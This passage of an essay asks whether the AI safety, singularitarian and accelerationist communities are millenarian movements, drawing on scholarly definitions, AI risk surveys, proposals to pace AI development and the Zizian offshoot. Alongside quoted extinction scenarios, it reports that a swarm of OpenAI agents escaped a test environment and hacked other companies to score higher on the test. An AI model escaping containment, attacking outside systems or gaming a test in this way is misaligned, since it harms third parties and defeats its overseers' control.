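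Singularitarians **meet** this criterion, at least by Wessinger's looser standard, since Kurzweil and the *Principles* both offer hope of escaping ageing and death. The community has no elect either. Most singularitarians would presumably consider it a failure if only the rich could afford to upload their minds, whereas the Taborites considered the death of sinners essential to their plan.

Accelerationists **fail** this criterion, although this is the least certain of the three verdicts. Andreessen promises great wealth to everyone but says he does not expect utopia. The founders of e/acc promise a magnificent future to intelligence, but do not say whether any living person will share in it. They also write of moving consciousness to new substrates. If they mean uploading people alive today, their wing of the movement would partly meet the criterion.

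## Is the outcome fixed by a higher power, or can people change it?

The Taborites believed God had already decided how their war would end and they were helping him finish it. Cohn's definition requires supernatural help. Wessinger's requires a superhuman agent, which could be an extraterrestrial instead of a god. Talmon's definition requires neither, but she thought millenarian movements believe history follows a predetermined plan.

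Cohn's requirement is the easiest to apply because it depends on what the believers themselves consider supernatural. The leading writers in all three AI communities attribute the coming change to engineering, economics or physics. Some members, such as the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, are also religious, but they were religious before they joined. None of the communities expects a miracle in Cohn's sense. Wessinger's requirement is harder to apply because all three communities talk about machines far more capable than people.

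### Is a superintelligence a superhuman agent?

Wessinger dropped the word "supernatural" to include extraterrestrials, which would work within natural law. A superintelligence would too, and people describe its power in terms that would suit a god. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that human bodies contain useful resources, "such as conveniently located atoms", so a machine that wanted them might quickly make humanity extinct. It also quotes Sam Altman, who thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, because it "doesn't care about us much either way". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that such a machine could design viruses or cause chaos just by talking to people, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

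People's hopes for superintelligence are as large as their fears. If an extraterrestrial that cured every disease would count as a superhuman agent, it seems a machine that did the same should too.

However, UFO believers think the beings they rely on already exist and can contact people. Wojcik describes how George King, the founder of the Aetherius Society, said that Cosmic Intelligences orbiting the earth had contacted him by telepathy in 1954. King then passed on their instructions for saving the world. In *New Religious Movements*, Wessinger calls this "charisma", meaning that followers believe a person has access to an unseen source of authority. Nobody can have such access to a superintelligence, because none exists yet, even according to people who expect one within a year or two. Roko's Basilisk comes closest, since some readers feared what a future machine might want from them.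 But Roko worked out what it would want by argument, which readers could reject.

People would also have to build a superintelligence. As Hinton put it, "we are constructing it". This alone doesn't rule out a superhuman agent, because followers sometimes help prepare their own messiah. Annie Besant's movement groomed the young Krishnamurti to be the World Teacher. But Theosophists believed that hidden masters were guiding them, whereas AI engineers have no such guidance. Alignment researchers try to give the machine human aims, which reverses the relationship between the believer and the higher power.

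Researchers can also do experiments on AI, which nobody has ever been able to do on the Cosmic Masters. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He thinks this is new, and that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world.

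This difference is smaller than it looks, because researchers experiment on today's models, not on a superintelligence. MIRI mainly fears that what works on a weaker system will fail on a much stronger one. Someone in 2030 might say of today's models what Amodei says of bacteria. Still, a failed experiment can change a researcher's mind about AI, and the Aetherius Society has nothing comparable.

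Whether a superintelligence meets Wessinger's definition depends on what people expect it to do. A machine that kills everyone would be a superhuman power, but it would not meet the definition because it would not bring about salvation. An aligned superintelligence that ended disease and ageing would fit the wording of her encyclopedia article, which requires only that superhuman agencies accomplish the salvation. It fits her later wording less well, because there the agent acts alone or with people who follow its plan, whereas people would build the machine to their own plan and only then leave the rest to it.

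### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

A movement can also rely on the course of history itself, without any agent directing it. Ray Kurzweil does this in *The Singularity Is Near* with his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that biological and technological evolution speed up because each stage uses the products of the last to make the next. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper, and later engineers used those computers to design better ones.

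Kurzweil's simplest mathematical version has two assumptions. The power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and computers add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to their power:

computer power = a × knowledge

growth of knowledge per year = b × computer power

Together, these mean that knowledge grows each year by a fixed proportion (a × b) of its current level, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last. A single technology, such as the vacuum tube, eventually reaches its limits, but he expects engineers to replace it with another before progress slows for long. He points out that computing kept growing through the Great Depression and the Second World War.

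"Law" is too strong a word, because the values of a and b depend on people continuing to pay for research and chip factories. In 1993 Vernor Vinge described what might make hardware improvement level off, which fits a trend better than a law. The law also lacks the will or plan that Wessinger's later definition mentions.

Kurzweil thinks the singularity will come whatever people choose, but that their choices can affect whether it turns out well for them. He argues that a general ban on dangerous technologies would take a totalitarian government to enforce and would drive the research underground, where it would be less safe. He does, however, support giving up particular dangerous capabilities and spending more on defences. In his later book, he says a good outcome depends on whether people can deal with the dangers.

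### The "will of the universe"

The founders of e/acc also believe that history has a direction, but they derive it from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord start from "dissipative adaptation", an idea they take from the physicist Jeremy England. It says that matter which absorbs energy from its surroundings tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and release more. They trace this to a result in the physics of heat, whose basic form is:

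probability of a process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(entropy produced ÷ k)

Here k is a constant of nature and entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder. Ice melting in a warm drink produces entropy, so it is enormously more likely than the reverse, in which ice forms and the drink warms up. This is the basis for Jezos and bayeslord's claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on a rationalist forum, restates their claim as a principle that favours ever more complex, intelligent and productive life.

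The equation doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It compares a process with its reverse and doesn't rank separate futures, such as one in which machines replace people and one in which they don't. It also doesn't determine how fast a process happens, which is a gap in the theory of a movement that wants things to happen faster. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, for example, graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamonds don't turn into graphite within anyone's lifetime.

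In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they describe it, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. They infer that rules which make companies more alike slow the progress of civilisation. The theorem concerns inheritance in living populations, so applying it to companies is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

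Jezos and bayeslord use language that sounds like submission to a higher power, such as "having faith" in this process of adaptation and following the "will of the universe". But they put the second phrase in quotation marks themselves and explain it as a thermodynamic bias, which makes some futures more probable without making any certain. They also think people can obstruct the process, so a movement to help it along has a purpose. They write that over-regulation slows progress and that trying to keep humanity in its present state would be a recipe for catastrophic failure.

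People's choices therefore matter mainly to the timing. Jezos and bayeslord believe that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored", so a society that refuses to build them would presumably lose out to one that does. This is close to Barkun's description of millenarians as people who want "to speed the inevitable result". A reader commenting on the *Notes* objected by comparing the argument to a doctor declining to treat someone's mother for cancer because the will of the universe was for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. Nobody would accept this as a reason, even if the doctor were right about what happens to the nutrients.

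### What the safety community does to prevent a catastrophe

The AI safety community has no equivalent of these laws. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence, state that condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The best-known statement of the community's concern, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already try to prevent.

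Much of the preventive work is technical. Researchers try to train models to pursue the aims people intend, test whether the training has worked, and study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer (interpretability). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to use the extra time from a slowdown to do this research and evaluate new models more carefully.

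Until recently, most people who wanted a slowdown worked outside the AI companies. That changed on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah, among others. A few days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324.

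The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow down later if necessary, but did not call for a stop or even a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argued that nobody knows what the future will bring, but that in many possible futures people will need this ability and it will be too late to start developing it.

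The signatories ask a government to act because any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Every company might prefer a world where they all slow down to one where they all race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. So they all race unless they can make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. The usual solutions to this familiar human problem are treaties and inspectors.

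Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Two things had changed his mind. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies in order to score higher on the test. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

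1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

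He thought even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the danger. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further and called coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei. Donald Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

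In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He outlined a law that would also require risk assessments and outside audits, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

Others in the community consider this much too weak. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires every relevant company and government to join in halting the race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough, and calls the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". The two sides disagree about how much people must do, but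 neither thinks the outcome is already settled.

### What the surveys measure

The most often cited surveys on this subject come from AI Impacts, which polls researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It asked them how likely AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The answers are not estimates of extinction alone, because the question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

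AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

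Other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what an audience at Harvard University thought before the discussion began. They had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, and were asked a slightly different question from the one AI Impacts used. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions a much lower figure from a forecasting tournament.

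| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| A Harvard audience | Nearly the same | Median in the 40–60% band, mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
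| Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction from AI this century | Near 3% | IDM |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | AI killing everyone within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of its question in the latest round, 26 per cent of respondents put the risk at 25 per cent or more. Among prominent individuals, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It notes that some of these estimates refer to extinction and others to a permanent loss of power. Hinton said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

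These figures suggest that most researchers consider the outcome uncertain, which is different from believing that people can change it. Someone might give extinction a 10 per cent chance and think that nobody can reduce it to 9 per cent. Amodei criticises this attitude in his second essay, describing people who imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the odds depend on how carefully people build it.

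A study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes closer to testing this belief. IDM reports that 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or vast damage to democracy or privacy, all of which fall far short of extinction. Under the assumption that cost-effective precautions were taken, every risk fell, and only five stayed above 10 per cent. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development, which suggests they think doing so would make a difference.

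### Is a secular warning still millenarian?

Wojcik's category of avertive apocalypticism, the belief that a catastrophe is near but that people can prevent it, fits the AI safety community well if it includes his secular cases. The community relies on research, law and diplomacy, which makes it more like Jonathan Schell's readers than the Catholics who prayed with Veronica Lueken. Most of the movements Wojcik studied taught that people could save the world only by obeying a divine or superhuman plan. The safety community has no such plan, so its members spend a lot of time arguing over what to do.

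Very pessimistic members fit the category too, because a warning can be conditional even if the person giving it has little hope that anyone will listen. Wojcik describes followers of Ashtar, the supposed commander of a fleet of spaceships, who passed on the message that people could avert disaster if they laid down their arms, but that they showed no sign of doing so. Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic about the odds.

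Richard Landes calls this kind of prophecy "Ninevite", after the biblical city of Nineveh, which God spared because its people repented when Jonah foretold its destruction. Prophets can use the story to explain why a disaster they predicted did not happen. Elizabeth Clare Prophet, who led the Church Universal and Triumphant, had named 15 March 1990 as one possible date for a nuclear attack. In the autumn of 1991 she told her followers that their prayers and fallout shelters had prevented the war, and she later cited Jonah in a book about prophecy.

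If superintelligence arrives and does no harm, safety campaigners may also be tempted to take the credit, and nobody could check whether it would have been harmless without their campaign.

Wessinger classes avertive apocalypticism as a form of catastrophic millennialism, which would make the whole safety community millenarian. The reason for this classification may be that most of the spiritual groups in Wojcik's survey promise a paradise as well as survival. Participants in the 1987 Harmonic Convergence, for example, believed that by meditating at sacred sites they had saved the world and begun a new age. But a campaign that asks only for a halt, or for embedded evaluators, promises no paradise, so calling it millenarian would be misleading.

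The researchers who expect an aligned superintelligence to bring a very good future soon are harder to classify. Their hope is a secular form of avertive millennialism. Landes's definition would cover them if they expect a perfect society on earth. Cohn's would exclude them because they don't rely on a supernatural power. Wessinger's would cover them only if the machine they intend to build counts as the superhuman agent.

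### Verdicts on agency and choice

| Community | Supernatural help (Cohn) | Superhuman agent (Wessinger) | A course of history that people cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Fails | Partly meets | Fails |
| Singularitarians | Fail | Partly meet | Partly meet |
| Accelerationists | Fail | Fail | Partly meet |

The AI safety community partly meets Wessinger's criterion, but only because some members hope that a superintelligence will cure disease and ageing. The other members see the superhuman power as something to prevent. The community clearly fails on the last point, which is a typical trait in Talmon's account but not part of Wessinger's definition.

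Singularitarians disagree about who or what would save humanity. The young Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to be supremely ethical, which made it something like a benevolent higher being. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so no separate agent would save them. Under Kurzweil's law, the singularity is inevitable, but its effect on people depends partly on what they do.

Accelerationists fail Wessinger's criterion because it requires an agent, and a tendency in physics is not one, whatever they call it. The founders of e/acc partly meet the last criterion, since they think people can delay the technocapital singularity but probably not prevent it. This applies more to readers of the *Notes* than to accelerationists who simply want fewer rules, since someone who lobbies against an AI law evidently believes the law could make a difference.

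## Do these communities organise and behave as millenarian movements do?

People can hold millenarian beliefs without forming a movement, so it also matters who joins these communities, whom they follow and what they give up. Talmon described how the historical movements recruited and behaved, though she treated most of these traits as typical rather than essential. In 1998 Dale Allison, a New Testament scholar, listed twelve features that recur in millenarian movements across cultures, and CenSAMM summarises his list.

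Three of the twelve criteria are beliefs. Members feel that their inherited worldview is under threat, think they are living through unprecedented suffering, and expect wrongs to be righted soon. Four concern the message: a fresh revelation, a new authority who passes it on, a charismatic leader, and an interpretation of events that explains why expectations failed. The other five describe life inside the group: revivalist enthusiasm, an interest in equality, broken taboos, strong loyalty, and "fictive kinship" (treating fellow members as family).

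Many groups would match part of this list. A new political party may have a charismatic leader, a fresh message, loyal members and a ready explanation for losing an election, so three or four matches are weak evidence that a group is millenarian.

### Who joins?

Allison's list, as CenSAMM gives it, omits poverty, but Talmon considered it important. In *Millenarism* she concluded that these movements mostly attract deprived people, especially those who are at once poor, despised and powerless. In medieval Europe they appealed more to migrants and others who had lost their ties to family and village than to people whose ties were secure.

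Two communities that overlap with AI safety survey their own members. The table shows their 2024 results, except the effective altruists' figure on religion, which is from 2022 because their survey doesn't include a question about religion every year.

| | Effective altruists | LessWrong users |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 279 |
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| White | 75% | 82% |
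| Education | About 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25 | 70% had at least a bachelor's degree |
| Students | 23% | 19% |
| Atheist, agnostic or not religious | 80% | 89% |

Few of these people resemble the medieval poor. More than half of the LessWrong respondents worked in or studied computing, including AI. About a tenth were unemployed, and 3 per cent were independently wealthy. The effective altruists' survey has not included a question about income since 2020. Incomes in the earlier surveys were surprisingly low, probably because so many respondents were students or had just started work. Few respondents to the 2020 survey said they had experienced financial instability as children.

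The figures have serious limits. Nobody knows the true make-up of either community, and people on the fringes are probably less likely to answer. The effective altruists' sample was about 40 per cent smaller than in 2022, and LessWrong's had fallen from 3,083 in 2016. Neither survey covers the AI safety community specifically. Asked whether they considered themselves members of the AI alignment community, only 24 per cent of the LessWrong respondents who answered said yes, while 29 per cent chose "sorta" and 47 per cent said no. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare instead.

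Even so, wealth and education don't rule a group out, because Talmon recorded exceptions. The Catholic Apostolic Church, which developed in mid-nineteenth-century England, was affluent, with few or no poor members. Other British movements drew many of their leaders from the middle class. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* warns that people of every class and level of education can get caught up in religious groups that end in violence.

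Talmon also noticed that many leaders came from a "frustrated secondary elite". Several medieval leaders, including Thomas Müntzer, were lower clergy who turned against the church. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now warns about what AI companies are building, fits this description fairly well. But many other safety researchers still work at these companies, some in senior posts.

Talmon also found that hardship often mattered less than a gap between what people expected and what they could get. In parts of New Guinea, unrest broke out among people who had never dealt directly with white men but had heard about them. Someone who comes to believe that medicine could soon end ageing might feel similarly deprived by the prospect of dying at eighty. This could explain part of the singularity's appeal, but this kind of deprivation is too loose a test, because every patient waiting for a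 new drug would meet it.

### Political helplessness and access to power

Talmon thought the most valuable recent research had connected millenarism with political helplessness. Some movements arose in societies with hardly any political institutions, or after a defeat had destroyed a people's political system. Others arose among people who took no part in politics, such as isolated peasants and recent immigrants. These groups had no regular way to voice their grievances or press their claims, so they turned to the millennium.

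Unlike the peasants who gathered around Tabor in 1420, the AI safety community is not helpless in this sense. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council. They don't speak for the community, but one of them, Dario Amodei, has since proposed laws to slow AI development. Campaigners also have access of their own. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed the July statement on pacing, and state legislators have written AI safety laws.

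Campaigners can have political access and still fail to get what they want. Donald Trump refused to slow down, and MIRI wants a halt, which is far more than Amodei is asking for. Talmon was describing people who lacked the means to act politically. These campaigners have the means but are losing the argument, though one who thinks everyone will probably die could feel as desperate as a peasant who has never met an official.

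Talmon wrote that responsive authorities can make reform possible and so deflect a movement from its purpose, and that shattered political hopes have sometimes led to widespread millenarism. Her account suggests that if governments listen, more members of the AI safety community will spend their time on audits and treaties. If every attempt at regulation failed, some might give up on politics and turn to passive despair or violence.

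Accelerationists are even less helpless. Their best-known ally, Marc Andreessen, is a wealthy investor, and Trump's refusal to slow AI development is the policy they want. There is less evidence about singularitarians as a group, but Ray Kurzweil and his admirers have never had to fight a government for permission to pursue their hopes.

### Leaders and followers

In the AI safety community, Eliezer Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate for the kind of charismatic leader Talmon described. In the 2024 survey, 41 per cent of LessWrong respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, his long series of essays on how to reason, and 22 per cent had discovered the site through his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the most common route. He has also used his authority over the community, for example by banning discussion of Roko's Basilisk.

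Yudkowsky's readers don't always follow his advice, however. He recommends signing up for brain preservation, but only 5 per cent of respondents had done so or were finishing the paperwork. Another 20 per cent said they would like to but hadn't got round to it, and 30 per cent said they didn't want to. If Yudkowsky were a charismatic leader of Talmon's kind, far more would presumably have signed up, since he presents brain preservation as a chance of escaping death.

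Yudkowsky also does not claim a private source of knowledge. He publishes arguments, and other members dispute them at length. Few people can check a technical argument about superintelligence, so most readers have to take somebody's word for it, as patients do when they accept a doctor's diagnosis. But other experts can examine his reasoning, and some who share his fears, including Paul Christiano, have reached different conclusions about how a takeoff will go.

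Kurzweil has many readers but does not direct them as a group. E/acc had a pseudonymous founder, Beff Jezos, whose followers could repeat his slogans without promising him anything.

### Ritual, taboos and family

The movements Talmon described were often ecstatic and deliberately broke taboos. The Sabbateans developed a doctrine of the "holiness of sin" after their messiah gave up Judaism. Nothing comparable appears in the surveys of AI communities. The nearest thing to a communal ritual is Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering with songs and speeches, which 22 per cent of LessWrong respondents had attended. Almost two-thirds had never been to any LessWrong meetup.

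Some members live unconventionally. A fifth of LessWrong survey respondents preferred polyamory (having several relationships with everyone's consent), although more than half preferred monogamy and only about 6 per cent had more than one partner at the time. Polyamory breaks a common rule, but people can be polyamorous without expecting the world to change, and nothing in the survey suggests that the two are connected.

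Effective altruists have stricter diets than most people. A quarter of those surveyed were vegan and another fifth were vegetarian. This is closer to the self-discipline Talmon found in a minority of millenarian movements than to the wild behaviour she found in most. But concern for animals would explain it without any belief that the world is ending.

There is more evidence of close social ties, though not of members treating each other as family. About 13 per cent of LessWrong respondents had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9 per cent had been in a relationship with someone they met there. Someone who found both her job and her partner through the community has a lot to lose by changing her mind about AI. Any close-knit profession puts similar pressure on its members, but the pressure may matter more in the organisations at the centre of this community than among LessWrong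 respondents as a whole.

The survey is also relevant to the first item on Allison's list, the threat to an inherited picture of the world. Some 63 per cent of respondents came from families that believed in God, at least half-heartedly, and 78 per cent were atheists themselves. This fits Émile Torres's claim that these ideas gave atheists a replacement for the faith they had lost. But the survey does not show when respondents lost their faith or whether they missed it. Many educated young people lose their religion without becoming interested in superintelligence.

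### Do the forecasts change how members live?

The historical movements often required a break with ordinary life, and some members destroyed their own property. The community as a whole has not withdrawn from society in this way, since most effective altruists have ordinary jobs. In the 2024 survey, 57 per cent worked full time, and the largest group of LessWrong respondents, 40 per cent, worked for profit-making businesses.

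Many effective altruists choose their careers for moral reasons. Among those highly involved in the movement, 42 per cent said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause, compared with 12 per cent of those less involved. Another common strategy is "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The share who had chosen it as their main career strategy rose from 10 per cent in 2022 to 15 per cent in 2024. These figures cover every cause, so they don't show how many people changed careers because of AI.

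Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022*, found that 84.1 per cent of respondents thought they were likely to still be involved in effective altruism three years later. Satisfaction with the community remained high, though it had fallen slightly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents could not be matched to a respondent in the 2024 survey. This doesn't mean they had left, since many may have skipped the survey or used a different email address, but an intention to stay is weak evidence of lasting loyalty.

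Giving up money can be stronger evidence. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares back. He was willing to make a large sacrifice for his beliefs, but he did it to be free to speak, not because he thought money would soon be worthless. Whistleblowers in other industries have taken similar risks.

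Plans for children are harder to interpret. Among LessWrong respondents, 83 per cent had no children. When asked about having children in future, 34 per cent planned to, 39 per cent did not and 27 per cent were uncertain. The median date they gave for the singularity was 2040, when a child born in 2025 would be about fifteen, so at least some respondents seem to plan for a long future. However, the survey didn't cover whether AI had influenced respondents' decisions about children, and with a median age of 31, many would be childless anyway.

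People can also act on a forecast without staking everything on it, as Zvi Mowshowitz advises. For example, someone might move into AI safety research but keep her pension.

### The Zizians

The group that comes closest to a violent sect is a small offshoot of the Bay Area rationalists. Outsiders call its members Zizians, after a blogger known as Ziz. Ziz came to California hoping to work on AI safety, then fell out with MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Ziz wrote that the two halves of a person's brain could have different characters, and that very few people were truly good. Members were strict vegans, and several lived in trucks on a landlord's property in Vallejo. In November 2019 police arrested four people in robes and masks during a protest at a rationalist retreat north of San Francisco.

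Investigators and news organisations have connected the group with six deaths between 2022 and early 2025. The dead were the Vallejo landlord, the parents of one associate, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two of the group's associates. Prosecutors in several states have charged people connected with the group, some with murder, though charges alone don't prove guilt. Some of the deaths also have no obvious link to beliefs about AI. The conflict with the landlord, for example, began over rent.

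The Zizians had several of the traits on Talmon's and Allison's lists: an influential leader with an unusual doctrine, a sharp division between good people and everyone else, intense commitment, and withdrawal from ordinary life. It is less clear that they expected collective salvation, so even this group may have resembled a millenarian movement more in behaviour than in belief.

Other rationalists had broken with Ziz and published warnings about the group before the killings of 2025. The community still bears some responsibility, because Ziz had learned much of this vocabulary from rationalist writing, along with the habit of following a moral argument to extreme conclusions. A community that tells young people the whole future depends on them should expect some to respond badly, and should look out for them.

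But the offshoot was tiny, and it regarded the community's main institutions as enemies. Historians do not judge all the Hussites by the Taborites, even though the Taborites were a large wing of that movement. *New Religious Movements* notes that millennialists are often not involved in violence, and that when they are, outsiders sometimes attack them first. Wessinger adds that a movement's fate depends on what it expects, but also on its leader's mental health, its members' choices and how outsiders treat them. Fears about AI that thousands of people share can't alone explain why a handful became dangerous.

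### A movement, an audience or an online identity?

The AI safety community is a movement in the ordinary sense, with organisations, donors, public demands and ways of recruiting people. It also fits Talmon's description of a committed core with a large, ill-defined following. Even in LessWrong's own survey, only 46 per cent of respondents considered themselves full members of the LessWrong community. The movements against nuclear weapons and for civil rights had a similar structure, so this doesn't make the AI safety community millenarian.

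Singularitarians were becoming a movement in 2000, but they lost their main organisation when the Singularity Institute turned to alignment. What remains is mostly an audience of people who buy Kurzweil's books and agree with some of what they read, but don't have to join anything or do anything together.

E/acc began as an online identity that anyone could adopt by adding a few letters to a profile. Its supporters are united by their opposition to AI regulation, and some have money and political influence, so accelerationism more broadly works partly as a lobby. The movements Talmon described demanded much more of their members. People don't have to risk their careers to support faster AI development, because investors have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into the technology.

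| Trait | AI safety | Singularitarians | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived or politically helpless members | Fails | Fail | Fail |
| Charismatic leader with special access to truth | Partly meets | Fail | Fail |
| Ecstatic or rule-breaking conduct | Fails | Fail | Fail |
| Strong commitment | Partly meets | Fail | Fail |
| Withdrawal from ordinary life | Fails | Fail | Fail |
| Tension with society | Partly meets | Fail | Partly meet |
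| Organisation as a movement | Meets | Fail | Partly meet |

The AI safety community partly meets the social description of a millenarian movement. Its core members are committed, and Yudkowsky has unusual influence, but most members live ordinary lives and try to persuade governments through ordinary politics. Its tension with society is mainly a quarrel with AI companies and accelerationists. Such tension is weak evidence that a group is millenarian, because CenSAMM reports that millenarian groups range from violent to deliberately conciliatory.

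Singularitarians fail this test, at least today, because they are an audience and have no collective behaviour to compare with that of millenarian movements. Accelerationists also fail because, although they are organised enough to influence policy, they show hardly any of the other traits. Both verdicts depend mainly on a lack of evidence, since nobody has surveyed either group as thoroughly as effective altruists have surveyed themselves.

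## Does the label tell us whether the forecasts are wrong?

People who call an AI community millenarian usually mean to cast doubt on its forecasts. They reason that prophets have predicted the end of the world, or its perfection, for thousands of years and have always been wrong, so similar forecasts about AI will probably be wrong too.

The claim about shape has some scholarly support. In an abstract for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, Steve Rayner wrote that prophecies of doom typically involve a force greater than human and a moral demand that people either reform in time to avert the catastrophe or build a better order after it. He thought modern warnings keep these features even when they claim a scientific basis. But Rayner was asking why such predictions are credible in some societies and not in others, not whether they are true.

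*The AI messiah* (Briggs 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the argument to AI. Briggs imagines a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in two hundred years but perhaps in twenty. The man says that everyone will die if people are not ready, but that if they are, they will enjoy heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. Briggs claims that most arguments for spending heavily on alignment research have this form. He gives such arguments almost no weight because all the earlier ones were wrong.

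### Hughes on millennial bias

A stronger argument is based on how people judge risks and doesn't depend on every past prophecy having failed. James Hughes makes it in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He names four biases, but concedes that each attitude is sometimes reasonable. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) identifies him as a director of the World Transhumanist Association, so he was criticising habits of thought in his own circle.

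| Bias | The error | When a similar attitude was or would be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian optimism | Expecting too good an outcome | Hopes for a new world order as the Cold War ended |
| Apocalyptic pessimism | Expecting too bad an outcome | Fear of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| Fatalist passivity | Thinking that nothing people do can change the outcome | A burst of gamma rays from colliding stars |
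| Messianism | Thinking that one person, group or project has a unique part in bringing about the millennium | The influence of a Gandhi, an Einstein or a Hitler |

We can check for some of these biases. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict that machines will let us escape death expect this to happen within their own lifetime. Progress in computing doesn't depend on the forecaster's age, so this pattern suggests wishful thinking.

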